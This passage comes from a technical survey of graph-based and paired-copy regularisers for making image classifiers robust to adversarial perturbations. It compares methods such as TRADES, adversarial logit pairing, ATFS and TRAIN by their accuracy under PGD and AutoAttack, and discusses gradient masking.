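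A stronger attack removed nearly all of the benefit. *Graphs for deep learning representations*, a doctoral thesis by Rosar Kos Lassance (2020), used PGD-20, which takes twenty gradient steps, at about the same signal-to-noise ratio, with ε = 0.01. That is less than a third of the usual 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Median accuracy was 5.2% with the penalty and 1.18% without it, whereas the network had classified about half the images correctly after one gradient step.

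The thesis also includes a black-box test, which applies perturbations made for one network to another. Rosar Kos Lassance concludes from it that gradient masking does not explain the improvement. Even if that is right, PGD had already found damaging perturbations for about 95% of the images, and no black-box result can change that.

Adding the penalty to PGD adversarial training, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, raised accuracy against PGD-20 only from 32.78% to 33.72% and left clean accuracy at about 76%. The penalty helped much more with random hardware-like faults. With 40% of the values inside the network randomly erased at test time, it raised accuracy from 35.20% to 55.63%. No adversary chooses these faults, so a guarantee about average behaviour suits them better than it suits attacks.

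Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, also constrain the similarities between clean images. Their starting point was an earlier method that trains a network to reproduce the pattern of similarities in the visual cortex of mice. They found that plain pixel similarity correlates closely with the brain-based values (r = 0.83), so they replaced the recordings with targets computed from the images:

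- 1 if the pixel similarity of two images is above a threshold, usually 0.8
- −1 if it is below minus the threshold
- 0 otherwise

The training penalty grows with the difference between these targets and the similarities of the network's features. It makes the features of most image pairs unrelated and aligns only pairs that look very similar pixel by pixel. An edge penalty, by contrast, would leave dissimilar pairs alone, and clean logit pairing pulls together the outputs for random pairs of clean images. Attias and colleagues suggest that training with their penalty leads the network's earliest layer to treat very similar images as small perturbations of one another.

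The method improved accuracy under random noise and under FGSM perturbations made for a different, unregularised network. It also increased the size of the perturbation needed by the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels and gradually shrinks a large initial perturbation. Attias and colleagues mostly ran this attack for 50 steps, but used 10,000 in a separate analysis of the perturbations' image frequencies. That analysis suggests that the method mainly protects against fine-grained, high-frequency changes.

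The method gave no benefit against SimBA, a black-box attack that changes one pixel or frequency component at a time and keeps the changes that lower the network's confidence. The researchers state that the method does not match leading adversarially trained networks. They tested it only against black-box attacks, which they consider more realistic, so the results can't show whether damaging perturbations have become rarer or only harder to find for an attacker with little information about the network.

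### Adding random perturbations

Jin and Rinard kept smoothness over the data but added new nodes around each image, chosen at random without running an attack. They aimed for stability, meaning that the predicted class stays the same under every permitted perturbation, whether or not it is correct. A classifier is robust at an image exactly when it is stable there and classifies the image correctly. The ordinary loss can train the classifier to be correct, so the graph can be used to make it stable.

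They argue that clean images are far too sparse for the usual graph. Even if each image covered half the range of every pixel value, it would take 2³⁰⁷² images to cover all possible ones, and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few to cover even 16 dimensions. An edge between two such distant images gives almost no information about the classifier's output near either one.

Resampling addresses this by using several slightly perturbed versions of each image as nodes. Jin and Rinard show that, if the perturbations are small compared with the scale of the edge weights, the Laplacians of the new and original graphs have the same limit as the number of images grows. With a limited number of images, the two Laplacians behave very differently, because the resampled graph has many short edges close to each image, where the attacker operates.

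The graph also has long edges between versions of different images, which Jin and Rinard remove to sparsify the Laplacian. They weight each edge by exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/s). For CIFAR-10, two versions of an image perturbed by 8/255 in opposite directions in every pixel value are about 3.5 apart. Pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two randomly chosen images are typically about 20 apart. If s is set to give the short edge a weight of e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, the long edge has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁴. Removing the long edges therefore changes the penalty very little, and the penalty becomes a separate sum for each image, which is quick to compute.

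The final graph therefore has no cross-image links. Each training step draws a random pattern ρ in which every entry is +ε or −ε, and forms the pair x⁺ = x + ρ and x⁻ = x − ρ. Because every pair is the same distance apart, the weights are all equal and can be left out:

R = Σ ‖f(x⁺) − f(x⁻)‖²

Using the largest permitted change in every pixel value matters because ordinary random sampling places fewer points near the edge of the permitted region.

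A second penalty applies to the network's internal units, which are ReLUs. A ReLU is active when its input is positive, which it passes on unchanged, and it turns negative inputs into zero. The pattern of active units determines which linear function the network computes for an image. Jin and Rinard penalise differences between the patterns for x⁺ and x⁻, using a smooth approximation to the number of units that switch. If no unit switches anywhere in the permitted region, the network is exactly linear there.

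The linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues suggests why both penalties are needed. If the model has n weights of size m, an attacker who can change each input value by up to ε can shift the output by εmn. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift it by only εm√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, where n is 3,072, a random perturbation causes about 1/55 of the worst possible change. Penalising the random effect still forces m down, which also reduces the worst case. In a network that bends sharply in a direction the random pairs miss, the worst case may not fall, and the penalty on switching makes such bends less likely.

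The results on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. Jin and Rinard trained an 18-layer residual network and attacked it with what they call an adaptive PGD attack, using 20 steps, 10 random restarts and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Output penalty only | 34.74% | 20.11% |
| Switching penalty only | 90.24% | 24.87% |
| Both penalties | 69.95% | 40.54% |
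| PGD adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The graph penalty on the outputs, used alone, reduced clean accuracy to about a third, presumably because the easiest way to make outputs stable is to make them nearly constant. Adding the switching penalty doubled both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. An extended version of AutoAttack lowered the combined method's accuracy from 40.54% to 36.90%. Most of the measured robustness therefore survived a more varied set of attacks, whereas Laplacian Networks collapsed under PGD.

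Training with random pairs also takes little compute, about as much as three parallel passes through the network. Jin and Rinard report 3 hours on one GPU, compared with 80 hours for standard PGD training. Random pairs may also make the network's robustness less specific to one threat model. Under perturbations with a straight-line length of at most 0.5, the network kept 57.53% accuracy, while the PGD-trained network in their comparison, which had trained on pixel-limited perturbations, kept less than 5%. But PGD training gave higher accuracy on clean images and on images perturbed by the pixel-limited attack.

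Jin and Rinard expect that very dense clean data could make resampling unnecessary. They note that the four best robust accuracies on a 2020 benchmark all came from methods that used a much larger set of additional unlabelled images. This is weak evidence that a graph of clean images is enough, because the best of those methods also trained on PGD perturbations.

### Verified accuracy

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Verification gives a lower bound by proving, for a given image, that no permitted perturbation changes the predicted class. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which this proof succeeds.

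Jin and Rinard used exact verification, in which a solver treats the on or off state of each ReLU as a choice and checks all possibilities. This is too slow for large networks, so they trained a separate small one with two convolutional layers. At 8/255, its verified accuracy was 21.04% and its accuracy under PGD was 25.56%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. Its clean accuracy was 36.66%. The 40.54% is for the larger network, for which they have no verified figure.

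Jin and Rinard call their 21% verified accuracy state of the art, but it is the highest only among the exactly verified networks in their comparison, where the previous best was 20.27%. Certified training, which computes guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs over the whole permitted region during training, had already reached 32.04%. Another certified method reached 35.2%, but with a slightly smaller perturbation limit and on only 500 test images. These figures date from 2020 and are not a current ranking. The best accuracy under attack they cite from the same period was 65.04%, almost twice the best verified figure.

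## What does linking each image to its own perturbed copy add?

Jin and Rinard linked two random versions of each image. The simplest graph that includes adversarial examples keeps this layout but links each clean image to a copy made by an attack. With n images, it has 2n nodes and n edges. If every edge has weight 1, the penalty is

R = Σᵢ ‖g(xᵢ) − g(x′ᵢ)‖²

No path in the graph joins two different original images, so the penalty can make the network smoother around each image but cannot share information between them. Several research groups have proposed versions of this penalty, mostly without calling it a graph. These differ in how the attack generates the copy, what the penalty compares, and whether a label loss is also applied to the copy.

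### A penalty on embeddings

Lee, Choi and Yoon (2015), in *Manifold Regularized Deep Neural Networks Using Adversarial Examples*, proposed the manifold regularised network, or MRnet. Like Jin and Rinard later, they considered training images too sparse to be useful neighbours, whereas an attack can create a neighbour at any chosen distance. MRnet takes one gradient step,

x′ = x + β ∇ₓℓ(θ, x, y) / ‖∇ₓℓ(θ, x, y)‖

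so every copy lies at a straight-line distance β from its original. Apart from ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights, the loss for each image is

ℓ(θ, x, y) + (λ/2) ‖a(x) − a(x′)‖²

where a is the output of the last hidden layer. The attack raises the label loss, the penalty measures the distance between embeddings, and the copy has no label loss of its own. Lee and colleagues worried that the gradients of two label losses might vanish when added together.

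A small distance between embeddings limits how far the class scores can move. Let w_y and w_k be the final-layer weights for the correct class y and another class k. The perturbation changes the lead of y over k by at most

‖w_y − w_k‖ × ‖a(x) − a(x′)‖

The copy keeps its label if this limit is smaller than the clean image's lead over every other class. But the limit depends on the final weights as well as the embeddings. Halving a ReLU network's embeddings and doubling its final weights would cut the penalty to a quarter without changing any output, and only the weight decay discourages this rescaling.

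Lee and colleagues describe MRnet as more resistant to adversarial examples, but their results tables list accuracy only on clean images. On CIFAR-10, MRnet and adversarial training with a label loss on the perturbed copies both reached 89.84%, while a network trained without the copies reached 89.10%.

### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, removed the label from the attack. They compare two sets of class probabilities, p and q, by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

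KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

which is zero only when p and q are equal. If p(x) is the network's output for x, their penalty is

max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + r) )

The attack perturbs the copy to maximise the divergence between its output and the clean image's output, and training then minimises that divergence. Each weight update treats the clean output as a fixed target and moves only the copy's output towards it. The copy has no label loss, so the method also works on unlabelled images.

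FGSM cannot find this perturbation because the divergence is at its minimum when r = 0, where its gradient is zero. For small r, the divergence is approximately ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, and the most damaging direction is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. Miyato and colleagues start from a random direction and approximate this eigenvector with one extra gradient computation.

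They also trained networks with random perturbations of the same length. This penalises the sum of all the eigenvalues of H, whereas virtual adversarial training penalises the largest. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the error on clean test images was 18.56% with random perturbations and 14.87% with virtual adversarial ones. On MNIST, random perturbations still gave a higher error than virtual adversarial training when nine random directions were averaged at each update.

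The method was mainly meant to lower error on clean images. In the one robustness check, the network trained with it misclassified perturbed images much less often than an ordinary network did. That check used the same kind of attack as the training, so it is weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, applied the penalty to the logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) minimises

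ℓ(θ, x, y) + ℓ(θ, x′, y) + λ ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

where z(x) is the vector of logits. PGD chooses the copy by attacking the label loss, the penalty measures the distance between logits, and both images keep a label loss. Kannan and colleagues argue that the pairing penalty supplies a signal missing from ordinary adversarial training, namely that a perturbed cat resembles one particular cat image.

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) interprets ALP as removing noise from the perturbed copy's logits, with the clean logits as the reference. But ALP's penalty is symmetric, so training can also reduce it by moving the clean logits towards the perturbed ones.

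The distance between logits is also an imperfect measure of how much a perturbation changes the prediction. If the clean logits are (4, 1, 0), a copy with logits (7, 4, 3) has exactly the same probabilities, yet its squared distance from the clean logits is 27. A copy with logits (2, 3, 0) gets the wrong label, but its squared distance is only 8. KL divergence ranks the two copies correctly, at 0 and about 1.06. Kannan and colleagues nevertheless found that ALP did better than virtual adversarial training on MNIST. They suggest that keeping the two sets of logits centred on the same value may help training.

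Clean logit pairing served as a control. It links random pairs of clean images, usually from different classes. For two images drawn independently, the expected squared distance between their logits is twice the total variance of the logits, so the penalty only makes the logits less spread out. A related method, logit squeezing, penalises the size of the logits directly.

Neither control uses perturbed copies, but both scored well. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, clean logit pairing kept 39.1% accuracy against the PGD attack, compared with 44.4% for adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues took this as a sign that clean pairing might be a defence that needs little computation, but the attack could equally have been too weak.

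### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived their penalty from a bound on the robust error, which is the share of images that some permitted perturbation can make the network misclassify. They call the method TRADES. For two classes, let the sign of a score f(x) determine the predicted class. Then

robust error = clean error + boundary error

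where the boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that a permitted perturbation can push across the decision boundary. For each of these images, some x′ gives f(x)f(x′) ≤ 0. The hinge function φ(t) = max(0, 1 − t) is at least 1 whenever t ≤ 0, so for any λ > 0

boundary error ≤ E [ max over x′ of φ( f(x)f(x′) / λ ) ]

The right-hand side compares two outputs and contains no label. For more than two classes, TRADES uses the corresponding loss

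ℓ(θ, x, y) + (1/λ) × max over x′ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

Like virtual adversarial training, TRADES searches for the perturbation that maximises the penalty and applies no label loss to the perturbed copy. But it limits the change to each pixel value and uses several steps of PGD, ten in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The search starts from a slightly noisy version of the clean image because the penalty's gradient is zero at the clean image.

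The penalty is the only part of this loss that involves perturbed copies, so changing its weight, 1/λ, shows the effect of linking each image to its own perturbed copy. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy against PGD-20 from 26.53% to 50.64% but reduced clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a larger network with several penalties and attacked each version with PGD-20, which could change each pixel value by up to 0.031 (about 8/255).

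| Penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from a copy with random Gaussian noise | 94.64% | 0.15% |
| Label loss on a perturbed copy | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

Linking each image to a copy with random noise gave almost no protection, so how the copy is perturbed matters a great deal. With a weight of 1, TRADES had higher accuracy than the label loss on both clean and perturbed images. This suggests that penalising differences between the two outputs can improve accuracy more than giving both images the same label.

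### TensorFlow's adversarial mode

TensorFlow's *Adversarial regularization for image classification*, a tutorial for the Neural Structured Learning library, describes connecting perturbed copies to their originals as building a structure "edge by edge". The loss in its example is

ℓ(θ, x, y) + 0.2 × ℓ(θ, x′, y)

According to TensorFlow's documentation, the attack perturbs the clean image along the gradient of its label loss, and the penalty is the label loss on the perturbed copy. No term compares the model's outputs on the two images. Despite the graph terminology, this is the adversarial training of Goodfellow and colleagues with a smaller weight on the perturbed copy's loss.

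According to the library's general guide, TensorFlow typically measures the distance between embeddings for neighbours from an existing graph, but for adversarial neighbours it measures the distance between the neighbour's prediction and the true label. The undefined neighbour loss in GReAT's second formula may also compare predictions with the true label.

In the tutorial, the trained network classified 95.1% of perturbed MNIST images correctly, compared with 51.5% for an ordinary network. But the attack used only the ordinary network's gradients. The tutorial never attacks the trained network directly, so the 95.1% does not measure its white-box robustness.

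The five methods compare as follows.

| Method | What the attack maximises | What the penalty measures | Label loss on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRnet | Label loss | Distance between embeddings | No |
| Virtual adversarial training | KL divergence between outputs | The same divergence | No |
| ALP | Label loss (on ImageNet, the score of a chosen wrong class) | Distance between logits | Yes |
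| TRADES | KL divergence between outputs | The same divergence | No |
| Neural Structured Learning | Label loss | Label loss on the copy | Yes, as the penalty itself |

### The ImageNet claim for ALP

Kannan and colleagues' most striking result was on ImageNet. They used targeted attacks, which try to make the network predict a particular wrong class, either a random one or the one to which it gave the lowest probability. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 16/255. Under the strongest attack they tried, a network trained with ALP had 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for their own adversarial training without pairing and 1.5% for the best earlier defence.

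Their attacks took at most 10 steps of at most 2/255 each. A pixel value needs eight full-size steps to move from its clean value to the limit, which left little room to change direction.

Later that year, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Increasing PGD from the released code's default of 20 steps to 100 significantly lowered the network's accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy under targeted attack fell to 0.6%, and the network assigned 98.6% of the images to the attacker's target class. An untargeted attack, which succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

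Kannan and colleagues acknowledged this result in private correspondence but said the figures in their paper came from different, unreleased models. The test therefore shows that the released network was not robust, but it did not directly measure the network behind the 27.9% figure.

The released network also differed from the method that the paper mainly recommends. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, point out that the network was trained with a label loss on clean images only, so the perturbed copies affected training only through the pairing penalty.

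Engstrom and colleagues criticised the training objective too. In Mądry and colleagues' min-max problem, the network trains on the worst permitted perturbed copy of each image. ALP also trains on the clean image, and on ImageNet its perturbed copies came from targeted attacks. A targeted attack pushes an image towards one chosen wrong class, so it may miss a perturbation that would more easily lead to a different wrong class.

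### Networks with and without the link

To isolate the effect of linking each image to its own perturbed copy, Mosbach and colleagues trained networks with and without ALP on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and varied which images had a label loss. They then searched for the most damaging step size and number of steps for PGD, and repeated the attack from many random starting points. An image counted as correctly classified only if every attempt failed. They measured each accuracy on 1,000 test images.

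They also trained their own clean logit pairing networks, because Kannan and colleagues had released none. On MNIST, with a limit of 76.5/255, accuracy depended heavily on the settings of the attack:

- 62.4% with 40 steps of 2.55/255 from one starting point
- 29.1% with 200 steps of 50/255 from one starting point
- 4.1% with 200 steps of 50/255 and 10,000 restarts

On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack reduced clean logit pairing to 0%. Its apparent robustness had come almost entirely from gradient masking.

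ALP did better. The table gives accuracy under the strongest PGD attack, first without the pairing penalty and then with it.

| Images with a label loss | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.0% → 88.9% | 0.0% → 10.7% | 0.4% → 0.8% |
| Clean and perturbed equally | 88.2% → 89.9% | 7.3% → 10.5% | 9.4% → 13.5% |
| Perturbed only | 88.0% → 85.7% | 6.7% → 6.4% | 16.3% → 16.5% |

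The CIFAR-10 figures are low partly because the perturbation limit was 16/255, twice the usual one. The best ALP network kept 10.7% accuracy, compared with 7.3% for the better of the two adversarially trained networks without pairing, a difference of 34 images out of 1,000. This ALP network had no label loss on its perturbed copies, so all of its measured robustness came from linking each image to its own copy.

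That did not carry over to Tiny ImageNet, where the pairing penalty helped very little when added to a label loss on clean images. Pairing helped on all three datasets when the label loss weighted clean and perturbed images equally, the version Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended. When only the perturbed copies had a label loss, pairing made little difference on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and lowered accuracy on MNIST.

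Even the gains that remained may be partly illusory. Mosbach and colleagues say it is unclear whether they reflect real robustness or a loss surface that still kept PGD from finding adversarial examples.

### How pairing can roughen the loss surface

The loss surface around an image shows how the label loss changes as the pixels change. Mosbach and colleagues plotted this surface for networks trained with clean logit pairing, logit squeezing and ALP, and found that it can have many local maxima. Engstrom and colleagues found that the released ALP network's surface was sometimes "bumpier" than an ordinary network's. PGD needed more steps to fool the ALP network but still succeeded.

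A pairing penalty can produce such bumps because it acts only on the perturbed copy that the training attack finds. Training is meant to lower the penalty by making the outputs similar for every permitted perturbation, but it can also do so by reshaping the surface so that the attack stops at a harmless copy.

Suppose the loss rises slightly as an image moves away from its clean version, dips, and then climbs to a high peak where the network gives the wrong label. PGD with small steps climbs the first bump and stays there, because the gradient on the far side points back towards the top. The output on this bump is close to the clean output, so the penalty is almost zero. The training loss therefore doesn't penalise the higher peak, even though it is within the permitted perturbation limit.

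Larger steps can jump over the dip, and a random start may land on the slope of the peak. If one start in 1,000 leads to the peak, 100 independent starts have about a 10% chance of finding it, and 10,000 are almost certain to find it. This is why restarts reduced the accuracy of clean logit pairing so sharply.

Training can also reduce the penalty on logits without making the network any harder to fool. For example, halving every logit cuts the penalty to a quarter but changes no predicted class. The label loss counteracts this where predictions are already correct, because smaller logits make them less confident, but it does not rule it out.

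### Why TRADES has held up better

TRADES matches its attack to its penalty more closely than ALP does. Its attack searches for the perturbed copy whose output differs most from the clean output, and training then reduces that difference. ALP's attack may choose a copy that raises the label loss even when another permitted copy's logits differ much more from those of the clean image.

The training attack on CIFAR-10 also had more room to search. Its ten steps of 0.007 could cover more than twice the limit of 0.031, whereas ten steps of 2/255 cover only 1.25 times ALP's limit on ImageNet. Both differences are plausible reasons for the better result, but Zhang and colleagues did not test them separately. The theoretical bound also does not guarantee robustness in practice, because it requires the true maximum over all permitted copies and PGD may find a smaller value.

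The evidence from attacks is stronger. Increasing PGD from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered the accuracy of the best TRADES network only from 56.61% to 56.43%. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, reports 53% to 54% accuracy for the same network under stronger attacks. The original figure was a few points too high, but most of the measured robustness remained.

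TRADES can still produce gradient masking. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed. One normal run kept 24.4% accuracy against PGD with ten steps and 20.3% against AutoAttack. Another run kept 28.7% against PGD but only 10.4% against AutoAttack, so choosing between them by PGD accuracy would have selected the network that was much easier to fool.

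Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 percentage points higher against PGD than against a black-box attack. With a batch size of 256, all ten CIFAR-100 runs with a penalty weight of 1 were unstable, compared with seven of ten with a weight of 3 and none with a weight of 6. On CIFAR-10, one of six runs with a weight of 1 was unstable, and none were with the higher weights. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also made instability more common.

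They trace the problem to competition between the attack and the penalty, because both act on the difference between two outputs. The network can overfit to the training attack and reach a state in which its outputs are hard to change with gradient-based attacks. In some epochs of an unstable run, it classified the perturbed training images more accurately than the clean ones. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, discusses this case under gradient masking and lists that problem's status as "still evolving".

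Li and colleagues also found a partial remedy. After each epoch, they measured how far PGD was from a maximum of the loss within the permitted limit. If the value was too high, they added random noise to the images in the next ten batches, and they never selected a network from such an epoch. Across the unstable runs, this reduced the average gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy from 14.7 to 4.5 percentage points, close to the 4.3 points in normal runs.

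## What do links between different images add?

TRADES and the other pairing penalties don't link different images, so their results can't show whether such links make a network harder to fool. In published comparisons, adding these links usually raises accuracy under AutoAttack by less than two percentage points. Gains under PGD are often larger, and much of the improvement could come from labels or a second network rather than a similarity graph.

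### A signed graph built from labels

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Feature Separability*, plotted the embeddings of adversarially trained networks. Images of the same class were scattered, and different classes overlapped, which they suggest lowers accuracy on both clean and perturbed images. Their method, adversarial training with feature separability (ATFS), puts all clean images and perturbed copies in one graph and connects every pair of nodes with one of three kinds of link:

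- a positive link with weight η₁ between an image and its own perturbed copy
- a positive link with weight η₂ between any other two nodes of the same class
- a negative link with weight η₃ between nodes of different classes

For example, three cats, two dogs and their perturbed copies make ten nodes and 45 links. Five links join an image to its own copy, 16 join other pairs of the same class, and 24 are negative links between cats and dogs.

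Labels alone determine these links, so ATFS needs no similarity threshold or pretrained network, and a positive link can never join a cat to a dog. The links also remain valid when the attack produces new copies, so ATFS can regenerate its copies for every mini-batch, using ten steps of PGD. GReAT would have to search for neighbours again.

ATFS gives each node i the score

F(i) = (1/|E⁺(i)|) × [ η₁ ln( exp(hᵢ·hᵢ′) / S ) + η₂ Σⱼ ln( exp(hᵢ·hⱼ) / S ) ]

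Here hᵢ is node i's embedding from the last hidden layer, scaled to length 1, so hᵢ·hⱼ is a cosine similarity. Node i′ is the node joined to i by the own-copy link, j runs over the other nodes of the same class, and |E⁺(i)| is the number of positive links at i. S is the sum of exp(hᵢ·hₖ) over every node k linked to i, including those of other classes. Training minimises α times the label loss on the perturbed copies minus β times the sum of the scores.

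Each fraction is a softmax, the share of the total similarity that belongs to one positive link. Negative links affect the score only through S, and their weight η₃ does not appear in the final formula. Suppose a node has a similarity of 0.6 with its own copy, 0.5 with another image of its class and 0.4 with an image of a different class. With η₁ = η₂ = 1, the loss −F is 1.05. If training changes only the last similarity, reducing it to −0.4, the loss falls to 0.87, whereas an ordinary edge penalty on the two positive links would stay the same.

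The softmax also discourages the trivial solution of giving every image the same embedding. Each link in the example would then have a share of one third, and the loss would be ln 3 (about 1.10), higher than at the start.

In a mini-batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images and their copies, each node has one own-copy link and, on average, about 25 other positive links. With equal weights, the own-copy link therefore supplies about 4% of the positive terms. Li and colleagues fixed η₂ and η₃ at 1 and varied η₁. Robust accuracy rose when they increased η₁ slightly and fell when they increased it further. They attribute the fall to weaker separation between classes. The formula supports this explanation, because all positive links at a node share the same total, so giving one link more weight reduces the share of the others. But the cross-image links were present in every run, so this ablation does not measure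 how much they contribute.

### What ATFS gains under AutoAttack

ATFS can be added to several training methods, including MART, a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images separately. The table gives accuracy first without ATFS and then with it, for perturbations of at most 8/255. WideResNet-34-10 is a much larger network than ResNet-18.

| Dataset and network | Training method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
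|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 84.27% → 83.74% | 49.44% → 51.99% | 46.30% → 48.03% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 81.64% → 81.88% | 50.55% → 52.24% | 47.95% → 48.66% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | MART | 83.07% → 82.79% | 53.25% → 54.50% | 47.93% → 48.39% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 91.49% → 89.95% | 52.71% → 58.82% | 44.07% → 45.89% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 89.82% → 90.30% | 56.83% → 58.86% | 48.14% → 49.93% |
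| SVHN, ResNet-18 | MART | 92.02% → 91.79% | 57.76% → 57.25% | 47.20% → 48.40% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | Adversarial training | 87.20% → 85.27% | 46.84% → 56.00% | 44.04% → 51.60% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 84.92% → 85.17% | 55.34% → 56.24% | 53.08% → 53.42% |

AutoAttack accuracy rose in every row, so the benefit is not limited to PGD, but the gains were often much smaller than under PGD. Adding ATFS to adversarial training on SVHN gained 6.11 points under PGD-20 but only 1.82 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the same combination gained 4.84 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack, another white-box method, but only 1.73 under AutoAttack. MART on SVHN was an exception, since ATFS lowered its PGD accuracy and raised its AutoAttack accuracy.

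The largest gain, 7.56 points for adversarial training on WideResNet-34-10, is probably due in large part to a weak baseline. Without ATFS, this network kept only 44.04% accuracy, less than the much smaller ResNet-18 trained the same way. Another paper's comparison, discussed below, lists 51.69% for adversarial training on WideResNet-34-10, about the same as the 51.60% with ATFS.

The TRADES rows are a better guide to the value of cross-image links, because TRADES already compares each image with its own perturbed copy. Adding ATFS to TRADES brought a gain of 0.71 points on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, 0.34 with the larger network and 1.79 on SVHN. Adversarial training with ATFS was 0.08 points ahead of plain TRADES on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, with clean accuracy 2.1 points higher, but it was 2.25 points behind on SVHN. The full signed graph therefore did not consistently match a well-designed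 penalty on the links between each image and its own perturbed copy.

### Copying a standard network's neighbours

Mi, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Topology-preserving Adversarial Training for Alleviating Natural Accuracy Degradation*, used links between different images mainly to recover the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. They argue that pulling clean images and their perturbed copies together also pulls the clean images away from others of their class, and they found that neighbourhoods get worse as the adversarial penalty grows. A standard network doesn't have this problem, so their method, TRAIN, uses one as a guide to which images should be close together.

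TRAIN trains two networks side by side. A standard ResNet-18 learns from clean images alone, while a WideResNet-34-10 learns by adversarial training, TRADES or a similar method. In each mini-batch, TRAIN computes the cosine distance dᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) between every two images in the standard network. If ρⱼ is the distance from image j to its nearest neighbour, image i gets the score

2 − (dᵢⱼ − ρⱼ)

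Dividing by the total score of all the other images gives pᵢⱼ, the probability that i is a neighbour of j. The same calculation on the robust network's embeddings of the perturbed copies gives qᵢⱼ. The penalty is

Σᵢ Σⱼ [ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ) + (1 − pᵢⱼ) ln( (1 − pᵢⱼ)/(1 − qᵢⱼ) ) ]

The loss term is zero when the two networks give the same probabilities. It changes only the robust network, so the perturbed copies cannot distort the standard one.

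Suppose the standard network gives a cat a similarity of 0.8 with another cat and 0.2 with a dog. The distances are 0.2 and 0.8, the scores are 2 and 1.4, and the neighbour probabilities are 0.59 and 0.41. If the robust network gives both images a similarity of 0.5 with the first cat, its probabilities are 0.5 each, and the penalty pushes the cats closer together relative to the dog. Unlike an edge penalty, it does not push the two cats' embeddings to be identical.

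These probabilities vary little. If no feature is negative, as is usual after a ReLU, the nearest neighbour is at most twice as probable as a completely unrelated image. The penalty therefore passes on the broad pattern of similarities across the mini-batch more than it passes on which images are close neighbours.

Mi and colleagues first tried to copy the cosine distances themselves, but found this hard to optimise because the two networks' embeddings differ so much. TRAIN needs no extra attack and adds about 3% to training time (30 seconds on a TRADES epoch of 1,079 seconds).

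On CIFAR-10, TRAIN raised the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES from 53.40% to 54.70% and its clean accuracy from 85.72% to 87.07%. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 25.94% to 28.95% and clean accuracy from 58.61% to 67.47%. The gains under AutoAttack were about half of those under PGD-20, which were 2.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.33 on CIFAR-100.

The CIFAR-100 gain also depends on the baseline. Mi and colleagues took the TRADES figures in these comparisons from another paper, which reported 28.66% accuracy against PGD-20. In their own runs, which used a slightly different training setup, adding the TRAIN penalty raised this accuracy from 31.53% to 33.90%. That gain of 2.37 points is much smaller than the 6.33 points over the published figure, though clean accuracy still rose by 7.29 points.

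AutoAttack accuracy rose by 0.12 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.14 on CIFAR-100 when TRAIN was added to ECAS, another adversarial training method. The experiments used a single random seed, so the CIFAR-10 gain could easily be chance. Larger mini-batches, which give each image more possible neighbours, made no consistent difference. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack accuracy was 25.81% with 128 images per batch, 26.07% with 256 and 25.41% with 384.

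### Aligning clean and perturbed structure

*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Topology Aligning Adversarial Training* (Kuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that encourages the relations among the training network's embeddings of perturbed images to match those among its embeddings of clean images. For instance, if one clean cat image is closer to a second cat than to a dog, their perturbed copies should keep that pattern. A link between an image and its own perturbed copy acts on one image at a time, while this alignment also penalises perturbations that change the images' positions relative to one another.

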